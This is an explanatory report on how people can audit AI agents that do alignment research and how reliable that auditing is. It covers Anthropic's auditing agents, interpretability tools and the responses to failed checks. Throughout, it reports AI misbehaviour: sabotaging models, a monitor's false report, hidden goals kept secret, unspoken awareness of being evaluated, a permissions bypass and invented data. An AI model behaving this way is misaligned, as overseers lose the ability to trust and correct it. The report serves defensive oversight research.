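An alarm is fairly easy to confirm if it comes with a prompt, a transcript or an experiment that other people can repeat, and the agent's honesty then hardly matters. In the test where Treutlein and colleagues mixed saboteurs with benign models, one benign model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The researcher looked for further clear examples of sabotage by that model, couldn't substantiate any, and correctly classed it as benign. In a real audit, the company would have followed up the remaining red flags.

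Sometimes people can confirm what a model did but not why. A model that adds a security hole to monitoring code may be scheming or just confused, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that the two call for completely different responses. The team thinks interpretability can help in such cases because researchers only need enough evidence about one explanation of one incident. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It considers interpretability good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, and proving that a model is aligned would require completeness.

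An all-clear depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a certain kind of problem, and d the probability that the search would find it. If the search never reports a problem in a sound model, then after it finds nothing the probability of a problem is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the probability p of a problem is 10% before a search, finding nothing lowers it to about 1.1% when the search catches 90% of such problems, but only to about 8.2% when it catches 20%. The report might contain the same sentence in both cases, so an all-clear should always come with the search's success rate on planted problems of the same kind. Ten agents that all find nothing don't amount to ten independent searches if they share an underlying model.

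The kind of search matters too. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material, and most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who only questioned such a model might conclude that the unlearning had worked.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025 Anthropic published success rates for three agents that help with alignment audits, which systematically search a model for tendencies such as sycophancy or hidden goals. Anthropic tested all three on models with planted problems.

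The first, an investigator, could chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on an auditing game that the company had earlier given to four teams of human researchers. The target had a hidden goal and had been trained to keep it secret. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four fully independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so running many copies helped much less than their number might suggest.

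If the prior probability of such a goal were 10%, a failed search by one agent would lower it to about 8.8%, and a failed search by the combined system would lower it to about 6.1%. Neither reduction would be much reason to release a model. The real success rate could also be lower, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. An overseer worried about a subtle behaviour should therefore expect a success rate well below 88%.

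The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. In the process, it produced many possibly concerning transcripts that a person then had to read.

Anthropic developed this third agent for its alignment assessment of Claude 4, where it found behaviours that the company described in the system card, the report published with a new model. One was the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a tendency to drift into spiritual themes in long conversations. The third agent mainly supplied leads that people could confirm by reading transcripts, which suits an agent that misses three in ten planted behaviours. The second agent has built several tests that Anthropic uses on its production models.

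Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the target's training data by meaning were key to winning the auditing game. In one example, an interpretability tool led the investigator to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator then confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour. Later results are less favourable to interpretability tools. On AuditBench, which has many more target models, Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results from tools that only prompt the target.

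### Translating internal activity into text

Some newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but training doesn't directly reward the description for being true.

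Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. They also report that agents with the tool outperformed those without it at investigating a model with planted misbehaviour.

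When Karvonen and colleagues tested the tool on natural behaviours, though, it did not help. They discuss what this means for system cards, which often include claims such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". That claim is reassuring only if believing the bypass was forbidden would have stopped the model. Reading the activations doesn't test that, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only "suggestive evidence". Ideally, someone would change the prompt or the activations and see whether the behaviour changed, although changing only the suspected cause is often difficult.

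Karvonen and colleagues also suggest stating which conclusions a reader could have drawn from the transcript alone and which required the tool, so that others can tell how much evidence the tool added. They still think the tools can be valuable, partly because most of the behaviours they tested were simpler than those in system cards. But a release decision needs evidence that the tools work on the harder cases, and their failure on the simpler ones is not encouraging.

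Anthropic's own use of these tools is consistent with this caution. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has a strong reason to improve them, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

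Such a monitor can be useful as one layer among several, even if it misses a lot. If it reports a problem that the other monitors missed, people can investigate. If it reports nothing, the other monitors should keep the thresholds they would have had without it.

### Where subtle errors do the most damage

Two findings with the same intended use can carry different risks. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides automated alignment work by what it produces, and notes that the three types differ in how much damage subtle misalignment in the automated systems could do. Empirical research designs and runs experiments, given some idea of what to aim for. Conceptual research works out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes particular AI systems more aligned, for example by auditing their training data or supervising them during training.

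Most interpretability experiments are empirical research. If an agent misreports the effect of an ablation, a script can repeat the ablation and expose the error. But Cotton-Barratt counts the design of benchmarks and measures as conceptual work, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. An agent's decision to measure deception with role-play examples is therefore conceptual, and repeating the experiments won't show that the decision was a mistake.

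When a developer uses an agent's finding to train a model, errors in the finding can end up in the model. Suppose an agent identifies a feature that seems to detect hidden failures, and the developer uses it to remove bad examples from the training data. If the feature doesn't respond to failures hidden behind polite language, those examples stay in, and the next model may learn from them. Testing the new model could reveal the problem, but not if the test relies on the same feature.

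The worst case is therefore probably a conceptual error that passes into direct work, because the same mistake can then affect both the training and the test. Choosing a measure takes people much less time than repeating all the experiments that use it, so a team with few expert hours should spend many of them on that choice. Cotton-Barratt similarly argues that specifying the right numbers to aim for becomes more important if automated empirical work arrives first.

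### When a check fails

A run may fail a check because the check is wrong. In the earlier example of a monitor with 12% precision, a team that discarded every flagged run would lose about seven good runs for each bad one. Before discarding a run, someone should use the original transcript and code to find out what went wrong.

Discarding the finding takes the least work, but it leaves the question unanswered. If the finding was an all-clear, the release has to wait for a new search. The team should keep a record of the failure, since five discarded findings with the same fault would reveal a pattern.

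Sending a rejected finding back to the agent for revision gives a false finding more chances to pass. If a check passes 5% of false findings and each attempt is independent, an agent with five attempts will get a false finding accepted about 23% of the time. The team should limit the number of attempts and use fresh held-out data for each.

Repeating the work with a trusted model removes most of the worry about deliberate deception but often produces worse research, as Qwen-3-Coder did with HyVE. If the trusted model can't answer the question either, the team has to use human experts or do without the finding.

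Rechecking the agent's earlier findings can take far longer. At 2.2 hours each, 300 findings would take one person 660 hours, or more than 16 working weeks. If the team knows that only 12 of them support a tool or a release decision, it can recheck those first in about 26 hours. How many more findings to recheck depends on the cause of the failure. A bug in shared code casts doubt on every finding that used the code. Invented data is a reason to recheck every run in which the agent met a similar obstacle, such as a failed download.

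The most drastic response is to stop using the backbone. The team loses the agent's output until it has a replacement, and must repeat its monitor comparisons and red-team evaluation on the new model. The replacement may be less capable or have undiscovered faults. Switching also doesn't correct the earlier findings, and other teams may still be running agents on the old weights.

One misread graph doesn't justify that response, but good evidence of deliberate deception does. When the evidence falls between these, the team can use the underlying model only to produce leads while people investigate the failure, with help from trusted models but not from another copy of the same model. The team should decide in advance which failures will trigger which response, because a team that is a week from release will be tempted to call any failure a bug.
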